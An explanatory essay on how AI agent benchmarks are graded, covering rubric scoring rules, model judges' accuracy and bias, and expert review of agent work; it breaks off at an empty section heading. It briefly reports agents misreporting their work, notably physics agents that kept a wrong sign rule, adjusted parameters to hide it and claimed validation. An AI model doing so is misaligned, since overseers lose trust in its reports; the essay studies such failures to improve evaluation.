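Partial credit is most useful for telling weak agents apart. In MYPCBENCH, two open models, Qwen 3.5 9B and the larger 35B-A3B, complete 2.7% and 7.6% of tasks perfectly, but their average rubric scores are 7.0% and 42.5%. The larger model evidently does much of the work and then misses something, while the smaller one hardly gets started.

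ShellBench grades all-or-nothing. The case for this rule is that a user needs a finished job, and a high average can hide how rarely an agent finishes one. The difference can be large:

| Benchmark and model | Average rubric score | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| MYPCBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% |
| MYPCBENCH, GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% |
| OfficeTown, GPT-6 Astra | 88.4% | 74.4% |
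| OfficeTown, GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.1% | 39.4% |
| OfficeTown, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 50.7% |
| OfficeTown, DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.9% | 13.5% |

On OfficeTown, Opus 5.5 had a higher pass rate than Terra but a lower average score. Assuming the tasks they passed earned close to full marks, Opus averaged about 34% on the tasks it failed and Terra about 61%. So when Terra fails, it tends to come close, while Opus tends to fall well short. Evaluation errors explain part of this difference, because they gave 14 of Opus's attempts a score of zero. But full marks on all 14 would raise Opus's overall average only to about 71%, still below Terra's. Opus is the better choice for someone who plans to use the results directly, while Terra could be better for someone who will revise the work anyway.

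ShellBench's results also support strict scoring. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. In one task, the agent must arrange a clinic appointment around a private calendar entry without disclosing the entry in its reply. Averaging the criteria would give a high score to an agent that found the right time but revealed why the user was busy.

But all-or-nothing grading fails an attempt for missing any criterion, even a minor one. A dinner note that only failed to name its sources got the same grade as one that recommended a closed restaurant. Koc and colleagues measured the wider effect by rescoring the same attempts without the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 18.8% to 38.4%. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the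 ranking. Among the harnesses, Codex moved from fourth to first, but the top four had been within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so almost any change could have reordered them.

All-or-nothing scores also depend on how many criteria the rubric divides the standard into. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 77% of tasks with 5 criteria and 51% of tasks with 13, the lengths of the shortest and longest rubrics in ShellBench. Real criteria aren't independent, since an agent that misreads the request will fail several at once, but adding criteria still lowers the pass rate. The pass rates of two benchmarks with different rubrics are therefore hard to compare, even if the tasks are equally difficult. More criteria also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and a single wrong "fail" is enough to fail a good attempt.

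I expect blockers with a quality score to serve most users better, because some failures ruin the work and others only make it worse. The rubric's author has to decide which failures are blockers, and separating them can change how good an agent looks. For example, GPT-6 Astra satisfies 88.8% of OfficeTown's critical requirements by weight, but it misses at least one in 20.8% of the tasks that have any.

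### Rubrics shaped like trees

For large tasks, a flat list of criteria becomes unmanageable. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asks agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. Its rubrics contain 8,316 individually gradable requirements, an average of over 400 per paper. OpenAI developed each rubric with that paper's authors, who know best which results matter.

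The rubric is a tree. The top node is the replication of the whole paper, which is divided into the main contributions, then into experiments, and so on down to leaves that a grader can mark 0 or 1. At a leaf, the grader may check whether the code implements a method correctly, whether an experiment ran, or whether its result matches the one in the paper. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the top node's score is the replication score.

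Suppose one experiment has three leaves, with a weight of 2 for the code, 1 for the run and 1 for the result. An agent that writes correct code but never runs it scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 for this experiment. If the experiment makes up a fifth of the paper's weight, it adds 0.10 to the replication score. An agent can therefore earn a respectable score without reproducing any finding, and a score of 20% doesn't mean it replicated one paper in five.

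The best agent at release, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. Those models are long out of date. A model judge graded the attempts, since marking thousands of leaves by hand takes experts a long time. OpenAI tested candidate judges against human grades on a separate set of attempts, and the one it chose had an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong passes and missed ones, and 1 is perfect.)

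PaperBench's averaging gives credit for every completed leaf, whether or not the essential parts work. *Mind2Web 2*, a 2025 test of web research agents, instead divides a node's children into critical and non-critical ones. If any critical child scores 0, so does the parent. If all the critical children score 1, the parent gets the average of the non-critical children's scores.

Gandhi and colleagues found this too harsh for PowerPoint, where agents often get partway through a task. They keep the distinction but use a different formula:

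parent = max{0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N)}

C is the average score of the critical children and N that of the non-critical ones. Failures on non-critical criteria, such as an ugly layout, can cost at most 0.3. (If all the children are of one kind, the parent's score is simply their average.) For a node with two critical and two non-critical criteria, the rules compare as follows:

| The attempt meets | Plain average | *Mind2Web 2* | PPT-EVAL |
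|---|---|---|---|
| Both critical, one non-critical | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| One critical, both non-critical | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No critical, both non-critical | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows how an agent that does nothing might score. Many PPT-EVAL rubrics include a non-critical criterion against unnecessary changes, which an agent can satisfy by leaving the file alone. A plain average would give this agent some credit, while both of the other rules give it 0.

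PPT-EVAL's critical criteria are still much weaker than blockers. If a node had five critical criteria and an attempt failed only the one about confidentiality, the attempt would score 0.80 on that node. That is reasonable for slides, where an error like a misplaced circle does little harm, but *Mind2Web 2*'s rule is safer when one failure makes the rest of the work worthless.

### Who writes the criteria, and what it costs

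Models now draft many rubrics, but the drafts need a lot of correction. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 propose a rubric for each PowerPoint task, including the code for its checks. Six human experts revised the drafts, exchanged them and revised them again. More than 81% of the drafts needed fixing. The work took about 150 hours, or an hour and a quarter per task.

The reviewers tested the rubrics by simulating attempts at different levels of completion. Gandhi and colleagues later ran a more formal test on 30 tasks. Annotators made two to four versions of each finished file, some of them deliberately incomplete, and sorted them into four levels, each with an expected rubric score: 0 for no progress, less than 0.5 for some progress, at least 0.5 for significant progress and 1 for perfect completion.

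The rubrics correctly placed all the untouched or irrelevant attempts, 44% of those with some progress, 62% of those with significant progress, and 89% of the perfect ones. Many of the errors on attempts with some or significant progress confused one of these levels with the other. The rubrics therefore identify complete success and complete failure well, but a difference between 0.45 and 0.55 on a single task probably means little. Not every mismatch was a rubric error. In one case, the annotator had edited the wrong slide and expected full marks. The authors fixed the problems they found before testing any agents.

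OfficeTown used many more experts, who reviewed criteria drafted by a language model. A separate model-based review checked for errors, gaps and unsupported restrictions. During construction, 71 specialists from eight professional fields examined 1,051 candidate tasks and their 32,274 criteria. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria. They were told to consider valid alternative solutions and missing requirements as well as correctness.

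The published benchmark contains 406 of these tasks and 4,836 criteria. Wei and colleagues can link human feedback to 394 of the tasks, while the other 12 were reviewed only by a model. After the experts had finished, they also adapted tasks and selected criteria without another round of human review. The project had 71 expert reviewers, but they may not have approved every criterion in its final wording.

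MYPCBENCH followed the same process with less human labor. A coding agent wrote the 1,191 criteria, and at least two of the paper's authors reviewed each task. This seems adequate for errands like ordering food, which need no professional training to judge. In ShellBench, each task's developers wrote its rubric, and two senior reviewers had to independently accept the finished task. ShellBench permanently dropped any task rejected more than three times, so that developers couldn't keep resubmitting it until it was accepted.

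All these authors try to state the standard before they see how an agent falls short of it. This is difficult even for experts, because people often recognise a fault when they see it but couldn't have listed it beforehand. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, therefore build rubrics from the corrections people make while working with an agent.

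In one system, a model writes initial criteria and an agent produces a draft. A person can then send comments, edit the draft directly, change the agent's plan or correct the criteria. A model uses this feedback to add or revise criteria, and the agent tries again. For example, if the person keeps shortening the agent's sentences, the model might add a criterion about simple wording. The cycle ends when the person is satisfied. The final rubric can then be used to grade the agent's first draft, which the agent produced before getting any help on the task.

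Thirty people each did 20 writing and visual design tasks in this way. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting rubrics catch 16.0–22.3% more failures in imperfect work than rubrics written by models or people alone. This is plausible, and the method is attractive because it collects criteria from work that people want to do anyway. But the method has an advantage on this test, because the criteria come from watching people correct an agent's failures. A rubric built around one agent's habits might work less well on an agent that fails differently.

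These rubrics also mix one person's taste with professional standards. If a designer always wants figure titles in bold, the rubric will include that as a criterion. A company needs such criteria when it adapts an assistant to that designer, but they are a nuisance in a public benchmark. To use the method for a benchmark, an evaluator would have to separate the criteria most professionals share from the personal ones, for instance by keeping only those that come up independently in several people's sessions.

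### Failures that nobody wrote down

A rubric can't penalise a failure that none of its criteria cover. In the original supplier rubric, the last criterion was about listing files, and no criterion mentioned confidentiality. An agent that wrote a perfect report, listed its files and attached the confidential price file would score 1.00. None of the combination rules would lower that score, because they use only the grader's verdicts on listed criteria, and a blocker must be one of those criteria.

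Such gaps can be large. One PPT-EVAL task tells the agent to apply a three-column layout to a slide, rearrange the content into the columns and add a new column that explains the difference between two medical conditions. The model's draft rubric only checked whether the slide had the right layout, so an agent could have met it without moving any text. Gandhi and colleagues' reviewers noticed the gap and added criteria for the rearranged content and the new column.

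Testing a rubric on deliberately bad work often misses these gaps, because the people who invent the bad attempts tend to think of the same failures as the people who write the criteria. For PPT-EVAL, they were the same people. Corrections from real sessions are a better way to find the gaps, because they address mistakes the agent actually made.

A broad criterion can also cover failures that nobody predicted. PPT-EVAL's software compares the original presentation with the edited one and lists every slide that the agent added, removed or modified. A criterion against unnecessary changes can therefore catch a deleted slide, a stray text box or an altered chart without naming any of them. For the supplier report, the nearest equivalent might be "the agent sent nothing outside the company except the report", which would catch the agent sending the price file or anything else confidential in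 the folder. "The agent did nothing harmful" would cover more, but the judge would have to decide what counts as harm, and the rubric was supposed to replace broad questions like that.

If evaluators discover that a rubric is missing a criterion, they can add it, but then they have to regrade every earlier attempt before they can compare old and new scores, which is only possible if they kept the files and transcripts. If they leave the rubric unchanged, the scores stay comparable, but agents still lose no points for the failure the new criterion would have caught.

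## How far a model can be trusted to apply a rubric

In large evaluations, a model usually checks the work against each criterion in the rubric. Its errors distort the score as much as badly written criteria do, and usually go unnoticed unless a person grades the same work.

### What the judge gets to see

In the simplest design, the evaluation software sends the model one prompt containing the task, the criteria, the agent's final text and instructions for formatting the verdict. This is enough when the final text contains everything needed to judge each criterion.

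A model judge often doesn't have the evidence it needs to apply a rubric. Suppose an agent writes in its supplier report that it checked every total against the quotes. A judge that has only the report can confirm that the sentence is there. If the judge also has the files, it can compare the totals itself, but it needs the transcript to see whether the agent opened the quotes before making the claim.

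*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 tasks that 42 physicists wrote from their own research. The agent gets a brief like one a professor might write at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to do the research and deliver numerical results and a paper. A program checks the numbers. Then a judge agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in the Codex harness, opens the paper, code, output files and transcript in a separate sandbox and applies the rubric. The researchers chose an agent over a single model call because some criteria concern invented results, cheating or the literature search, which can't be judged from the paper alone.

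A grading system can also run the software it grades. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 129 coding tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents. To grade a solution, one agent reads the source code, another starts the application and tries it out, and a judge model scores the work from the evidence they collect. Reading the code can show that a button has a function attached, but someone has to press the button to find out whether it works. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the server side of a workflow manager but left a placeholder where the pages and forms should have been, and the judge gave it 0 out of 2 for interaction.

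A judge may overlook evidence even when it has access to it. On one physics task, experts found that in two of the agent's three attempts, the judge had missed measurements the agent had made.

### The whole rubric at once, or one criterion per call

An evaluator can ask the judge model for all the verdicts in one call or, as APEX-Accounting does, make a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls keep the judge focused on one question at a time, but it must reread the work for each one. A single call is cheaper and lets the judge take into account how the criteria relate to each other.

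*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared these and other designs on four sets of work that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, 596 responses to harmful requests, and 70 transcripts of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. It measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. The DNA transcripts have scores from 0 to 6, so an error of 0.04 is about a quarter of a point.

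| Judge model | DNA, whole rubric | DNA, item by item | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

On the DNA transcripts, every model did better with the whole rubric in one prompt. On the biology answers, which have up to 22 rubric items each, the three smaller models did better with one item per prompt. Most of the biology differences are within the margin of error, but the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once.

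More elaborate designs often made things worse. When a model rewrote the rubric in greater detail, GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests rose from 0.098 to 0.436. Software that tuned the prompt on synthetic examples raised it to 0.469, perhaps because the tuning fitted the examples too closely. (On the DNA transcripts, four of the five models had exactly the same error with tuned prompts, 0.188. This suggests that the prompts led them to give much the same grade whatever the work was like.)

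These results support starting with the simple design, but the models tested are old and don't reason before they answer, so current ones may handle long lists better. Measuring error in the total score also hides mistakes that cancel out. If the judge wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another, the total is still right. These mistakes don't cancel under all-or-nothing scoring, so a benchmark like ShellBench needs a comparison of individual verdicts.

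### When the judge can't tell

A judge that has to answer "pass" or "fail" must guess when the evidence is missing. Evaluators can allow a third answer, "unknown", but then they have to decide how to count it.

The judge in *Trace2Eval* records missing evidence separately from defects in the work. If no grading run produces a valid grade for a quality, the software leaves that quality out and rescales the other weights. For example, whether the code runs counts for 20% of the score. Suppose an application earns full marks for everything else, but the grading machine crashes before the application starts. The application scores 100, whereas it would score 80 if the missing grade counted as a failure.

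Leaving the unknown criterion out is fair here because the evaluator's machine was at fault. But if an agent delivered a design as a blurry picture, the same rule would reward it for producing work that nobody can check. The judge should therefore record why it couldn't decide. If the unknown criterion is a blocker, it makes sense for a person to look at the work.

### Testing the judge against people

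To test a judge, experts grade a sample of the same work without seeing the judge's verdicts. The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and the experts give the same verdict.

Raw agreement can be high for a useless judge. If 90 of 100 attempts are good, a judge that always answers "pass" agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

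κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes work. The experts pass 90% and the judge passes 100%, so pₒ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, which means the agreement is no better than chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

An evaluator also needs the judge's false pass rate (the share of bad work it passes) and false fail rate (the share of good work it fails), because kappa doesn't show which way the judge errs. A judge that passes everything has a false pass rate of 100% and a false fail rate of 0%.

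Kappa also depends on how much of the work is good. Take a judge that passes 95% of good work and 15% of bad work:

| Share of work that is good | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pass rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 0.71 | 87% |
| 40% | 89% | 0.78 | 47% |
| 5% | 86% | 0.34 | 19% |

Kappa changes from row to row even though the judge's error rates don't, so kappas from an easy benchmark and a hard one aren't comparable. False passes matter a lot on hard benchmarks because so much of the work is bad. In the last row, passing 15% of the bad work nearly quadruples the reported pass rate.

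The reliability of these statistics depends on the sample behind them, which can be tiny. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can find the problems that human engineers pointed out in proposed code changes. A judge model labels each of the tested model's comments as confirmed (a human raised the same issue), plausible (true, but no human raised it) or fabricated. According to the abstract, the judge was validated at a kappa of 0.75.

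That figure comes from 30 labels, ten of each kind, of which 25 matched an independent application of the rubric. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.95, so the judge could be mediocre or excellent. Kumar doesn't say who applied the rubric for the comparison. A second judge model also labelled 127 comments and agreed with the first on 78.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. This sample is larger, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

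Evaluators need about 200 bad attempts graded by experts to estimate a false pass rate of around 15% to within five percentage points. That much expert grading is expensive, which helps explain why they often use less informative measures. OpenAI's test of the PaperBench judge, for example, is usually quoted as a single F1 score.

### What the errors do to a pass rate

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and the judge passes 95% of good work and 15% of bad work. The reported pass rate is:

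0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.38 + 0.09 = 47%

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = (0.47 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 40%

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. Suppose a second agent also succeeds 40% of the time but describes its failures more convincingly, so the judge passes 25% of its bad work. Its reported rate is 38% + 15% = 53%. The formula corrects this to 47.5%, so the second agent still looks 7.5 points better than the first. Evaluators comparing agents should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each one.

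Poor estimates of the error rates also make the correction unreliable. If experts found that the judge had passed 3 of 20 bad attempts, the estimated false pass rate would be 15%, but the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. With those two values, the formula gives corrected success rates of 47% and 19%, respectively. With so few graded attempts, it is more honest to report the range than a single corrected figure.

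All-or-nothing scoring compounds the judge's errors just as it compounds the agent's. If the judge gets each of ten criteria right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a perfect attempt passes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 95% of perfect attempts to pass, the judge would have to be right about each criterion 99.5% of the time.

The same rule makes false passes rare. An attempt that misses one criterion passes only if the judge errs on that criterion and gets the other nine right, which happens about 3% of the time. If 40% of attempts were perfect and the rest each missed one criterion, the reported pass rate would be about 26%. So a strict rubric can make agents look much worse than they are, even if the judge seems accurate on each criterion.

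Real errors aren't independent. A judge that can't open a spreadsheet may get six criteria wrong at once, and errors grouped this way affect fewer attempts. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of attempts, 95% of perfect work would pass. Finding out where a judge falls between 60% and 95% requires comparing its verdicts on whole attempts with those of experts.

### An expert audit of failed attempts

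You et al. made such a comparison for GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts, three on each task. Each task's author examined the attempts and explained the failures, and a team of physicists then checked these explanations against the transcripts and files. They concluded that nine attempts had been wrongly marked as failures. Correcting these raises the number of passes from 25 to 34, and the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

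The judge was responsible for only one of the nine. In that case, according to the notes, an energy value was printed correctly but lost its minus sign when software read the page. Flaws in the task design, such as unclear instructions or too strict a tolerance, caused the other eight. One task asked for such a large grid of values that a correct calculation ended in a run-time error. After the team fixed the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, the pass rate was 19.6%, close to the experts' figure.

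The auditors also flagged more than 20 attempts in which a check or criterion had the wrong result but the overall verdict was still right. On a battery-modelling task, for example, the judge penalised agents for leaving out measured curves that they were forbidden to download, but the attempts also failed for other reasons. As agents improve and have fewer real failures, such mistakes will make more verdicts wrong.

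The audit searched for good work that had failed, so it provides no false pass rate. If the judge also accepted some bad papers, the true pass rate is below 20.2%. To find out, experts would have to read the passing papers as sceptically as they read the failing ones.

Another test was to give the judge work already known to be good. For 33 tasks, the authors supplied their own papers or manuscripts, and the judge graded them on the criteria that apply to a paper. The papers scored 96.2% on average. But at least one blocker applied to the paper on 19 of these tasks, and on three of those 19 the paper failed a blocker. One of those three tasks is about shaping laser light with holograms, and the auditors had labelled all three of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at it as false fails. Grading a reference solution can therefore reveal a bad blocker as well as a broken pass/fail check.

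### Calibrating the judge

If a judge disagrees with experts, an evaluator can rewrite the judge's instructions and test it again. Shi and colleagues calibrated the human graders first. Two annotators with software development experience independently scored the same applications from 0 to 2 on 11 qualities, such as robustness and readability. The team compared their scores and reasons, clarified the rubric wherever it was ambiguous, and repeated the process until agreement was high. A third annotator then studied the applications and both sets of scores to set the reference grades.

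Next, the researchers gave the judge the rubric written for people, but its grades didn't match the reference well enough. Over several rounds, they compared its grades and reasons with the reference and revised only its scoring instructions. They specified what evidence to inspect, how serious a defect has to be for each grade, and where one quality ends and the next begins, so that the judge wouldn't penalise the same defect twice. The judge needed explicit instructions on whether a flaw matters in a particular project, which a human developer can often tell from experience.

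After calibration, the judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether work was usable (graded above 0), and the human annotators averaged 92.9%. This is a good result for a coarse question. But the models' first attempts in this benchmark averaged 77–92% of the maximum score, so grades of 0 can't have been very common. If the calibration work was similar, a judge that called everything usable would also have agreed with the reference fairly often. Shi and colleagues therefore also compute kappa for each quality, and acknowledge that the judge's agreement with people still needs to improve.

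A judge tuned on a set of graded work tends to do better on that set than on new work, so it is safer to set aside some of the experts' grades before tuning and use them only for the final test.

When agents revised their work using instructions based on the judge's criticism, scores rose by an average of 10.05 points out of 100 across 19 combinations of model and harness. Repeating the original request helped less in a comparison on five of the models. This shows that agents can act on the criticism, but the same judge graded the revisions, so the higher scores could partly reflect better compliance with the judge's preferences. Individual cases provide more convincing evidence. For instance, after feedback, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added the missing pages and forms to its workflow manager, and a browser test confirmed that they worked.

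### Biases towards certain agents

The ranking of agents mostly holds if the judge is equally harsh to all of them, but it can change if the judge favours some, and the correction formula doesn't fix that.

A model may favour work from its own family. To test this, You et al. had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade attempts from the first round of their evaluation that GPT-5.6 Sol had already graded. The judges could disagree only about attempts that had passed the numerical checks, because the others had already failed.

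| Attempts by | Passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Passed by Claude Opus 5.5 | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 26 | 48 of 53 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 44 | 58 of 67 | 0.72 |

The two judges were about equally strict with GPT-6 Astra, but eight of Claude's attempts passed only with the Claude judge and one passed only with the GPT judge. If the judges were equally strict with Claude too, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so this is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a difference. Experts would have to read the nine disputed attempts to find out whether the Claude judge is too lenient with Claude or the GPT judge is too strict.

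Using a judge from another family therefore changed the total by seven passes out of 166 attempts. Switching judges doesn't help much when the benchmark compares both families, because a judge from either one also grades its own family's models. For the published results, GPT-5.6 Sol graded everything, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 27.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 23.2%. Any bias towards GPT models would have reduced Claude's lead, so it can't explain why Claude came first.

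Model judges also tend to favor longer answers, a weakness that Dev and colleagues list among those found by earlier research. With a rubric, a long answer has more chances to contain a sentence that resembles what a criterion requires. But long answers may also be better, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of this bias. A better test is to pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see whether the verdicts change.

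A judge may also accept an agent's false claims about its own work. On one physics task, agents kept an incorrect sign rule, adjusted other parameters to compensate, and then claimed to have validated the result, although their own appendix recorded the unresolved problem. A judge that read only the main text might well have accepted the claim. Access to the code and transcript should help, but You and colleagues didn't compare their judge with one that sees only the paper, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An evaluator could measure it by changing only the agent's description of its files and counting how many verdicts change.

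### Better models and repeated grading

The choice of judge model made a large difference in the RAND study. GPT-4.1 nano had an error of 0.129 on the DNA transcripts, compared with 0.041 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.038 for GPT-4.1, all with the same simple prompt. Prometheus, a model specially trained for grading, had an error of 0.346 on the harmful requests, compared with 0.098 for GPT-4.1. Dev and colleagues think Prometheus did worse mainly because it was built on an older and weaker model. It is therefore better to try a stronger general model before trying a more complicated prompt.

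Evaluators can also grade each attempt several times. *Trace2Eval* averages the grades from three runs, each collecting its own evidence. Repeated grading can help a lot if the judge's errors are independent from run to run. If a judge errs on 5% of criteria, the majority of three verdicts would then be wrong only 0.7% of the time. With ten criteria and all-or-nothing scoring, perfect work would pass 93% of the time instead of 60%.

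But repeating the grading only removes errors that vary between runs. If the judge misunderstands a criterion, it will probably make the same mistake in all three runs, and the majority vote will be wrong too. Shi and colleagues therefore measure consistency between runs separately from agreement with people.

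## Experts judging the finished work

Evaluators test judge models against human verdicts, so these tests are only as reliable as those verdicts. Experts also grade agents directly, usually when the work is too varied or subtle for a program or model to grade. What experts notice depends partly on the question they are asked.

### Scoring, comparing and accepting

An expert can fill in a rubric, as a judge model does. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a study of code written by an agent, used five yes/no questions about the code's core function, tests, documentation, formatting and any other quality problems. A program could do little with the last question, but an experienced programmer can recognise working code that will be hard to change later. The agent's developer can see from the answers what went wrong. As with any rubric, a flaw that fits none of the questions doesn't affect the score.

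In a blind comparison, an expert gets two pieces of work made for the same request, one by an agent and one by a professional, and picks the better one without knowing who made which. Nobody has to define good work in advance, so the expert can consider faults that a rubric leaves out. For example, a slide deck can meet every criterion in a rubric and still look amateurish beside a professional's version. But the verdict is only relative, so it doesn't show whether either piece is good enough to use.

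Asking experts "would you accept this?" holds the work to an absolute standard. The expert imagines being the client who commissioned the work, or the person responsible for the software, and rejects it for any fault that would stop them from using it, even one nobody thought to list, but overlooks trivial faults. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, first tried detailed rubrics for their test of freelance projects. They found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to asking whether a reasonable client would accept it. They also require a written justification, because a "no" without reasons doesn't help anyone improve the agent.

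### Code that passes its tests

METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed those developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks by hand and asked whether the project could merge it, meaning add it to the official code, without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

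All four attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One didn't implement the core function correctly. In another, the agent wrote a function that cuts up text containing emoji. Its code passed every test and did the same thing as the human version, but it ignored a function the project already had for part of the job. METR estimated that this attempt needed 15 minutes of repairs and that the four needed 26 minutes on average. That average is about a third of the time a developer would need for the whole task, so the agent's work still had some value.

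Four changes is a tiny sample. Even if maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into a project) would accept 40% of such changes, all four would be rejected 13% of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of these projects, which have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) addressed both problems. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet). Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and together they covered 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from a model, and they accepted each one or requested revisions.

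They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged. Across all attempts, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

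The adjustment treats the rejected human changes as noise, which is reasonable but uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the true baseline could plausibly be from 54% to 81%, which would give the model with 34% accepted an adjusted score between 42% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they mostly disagreed about finishing touches.

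Some rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had given false passes. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, problems the tests weren't meant to detect. The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

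The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so these figures can't show whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter maintainer.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally reads the maintainer's comments and revises the change. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents, since every change that had passed in the 2025 study had that fault. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' automated checks, which made the study less realistic than normal review. The newest model tested was Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better.

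### Comparison with a professional

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, mainly uses blind comparison (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For the 220 tasks in the public set, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and reference files and ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

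Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. It was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. A single preference mixes the two, so a buyer who cares mostly about correct calculations shouldn't simply choose the model with the highest win rate. (These results cover only models from 2025.)

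The losses also vary a lot in severity, which a win rate doesn't measure. Other experts reviewed a set of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning a client could have used the work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" category, which made up 3% of all ratings, is for mistakes like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

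### Acceptance by a client

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The professionals who originally did them needed 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

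The best agent in the original study, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest rates as 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this update to July 2026 and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. Better models account for only part of the increase, because the newer agents also had better software, including a second agent that criticised each draft before submission.

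GPT-5's results illustrate how much expert verdicts depend on the work being judged and the question asked. Its win rate on GDPval was 39.0%, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 1.7%. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take longer and involve far more visual work, which probably explains much of the difference. Both benchmarks use complete, self-contained briefs. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores would not mean AI could automate whole professions.

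### Research judged by people who know the question

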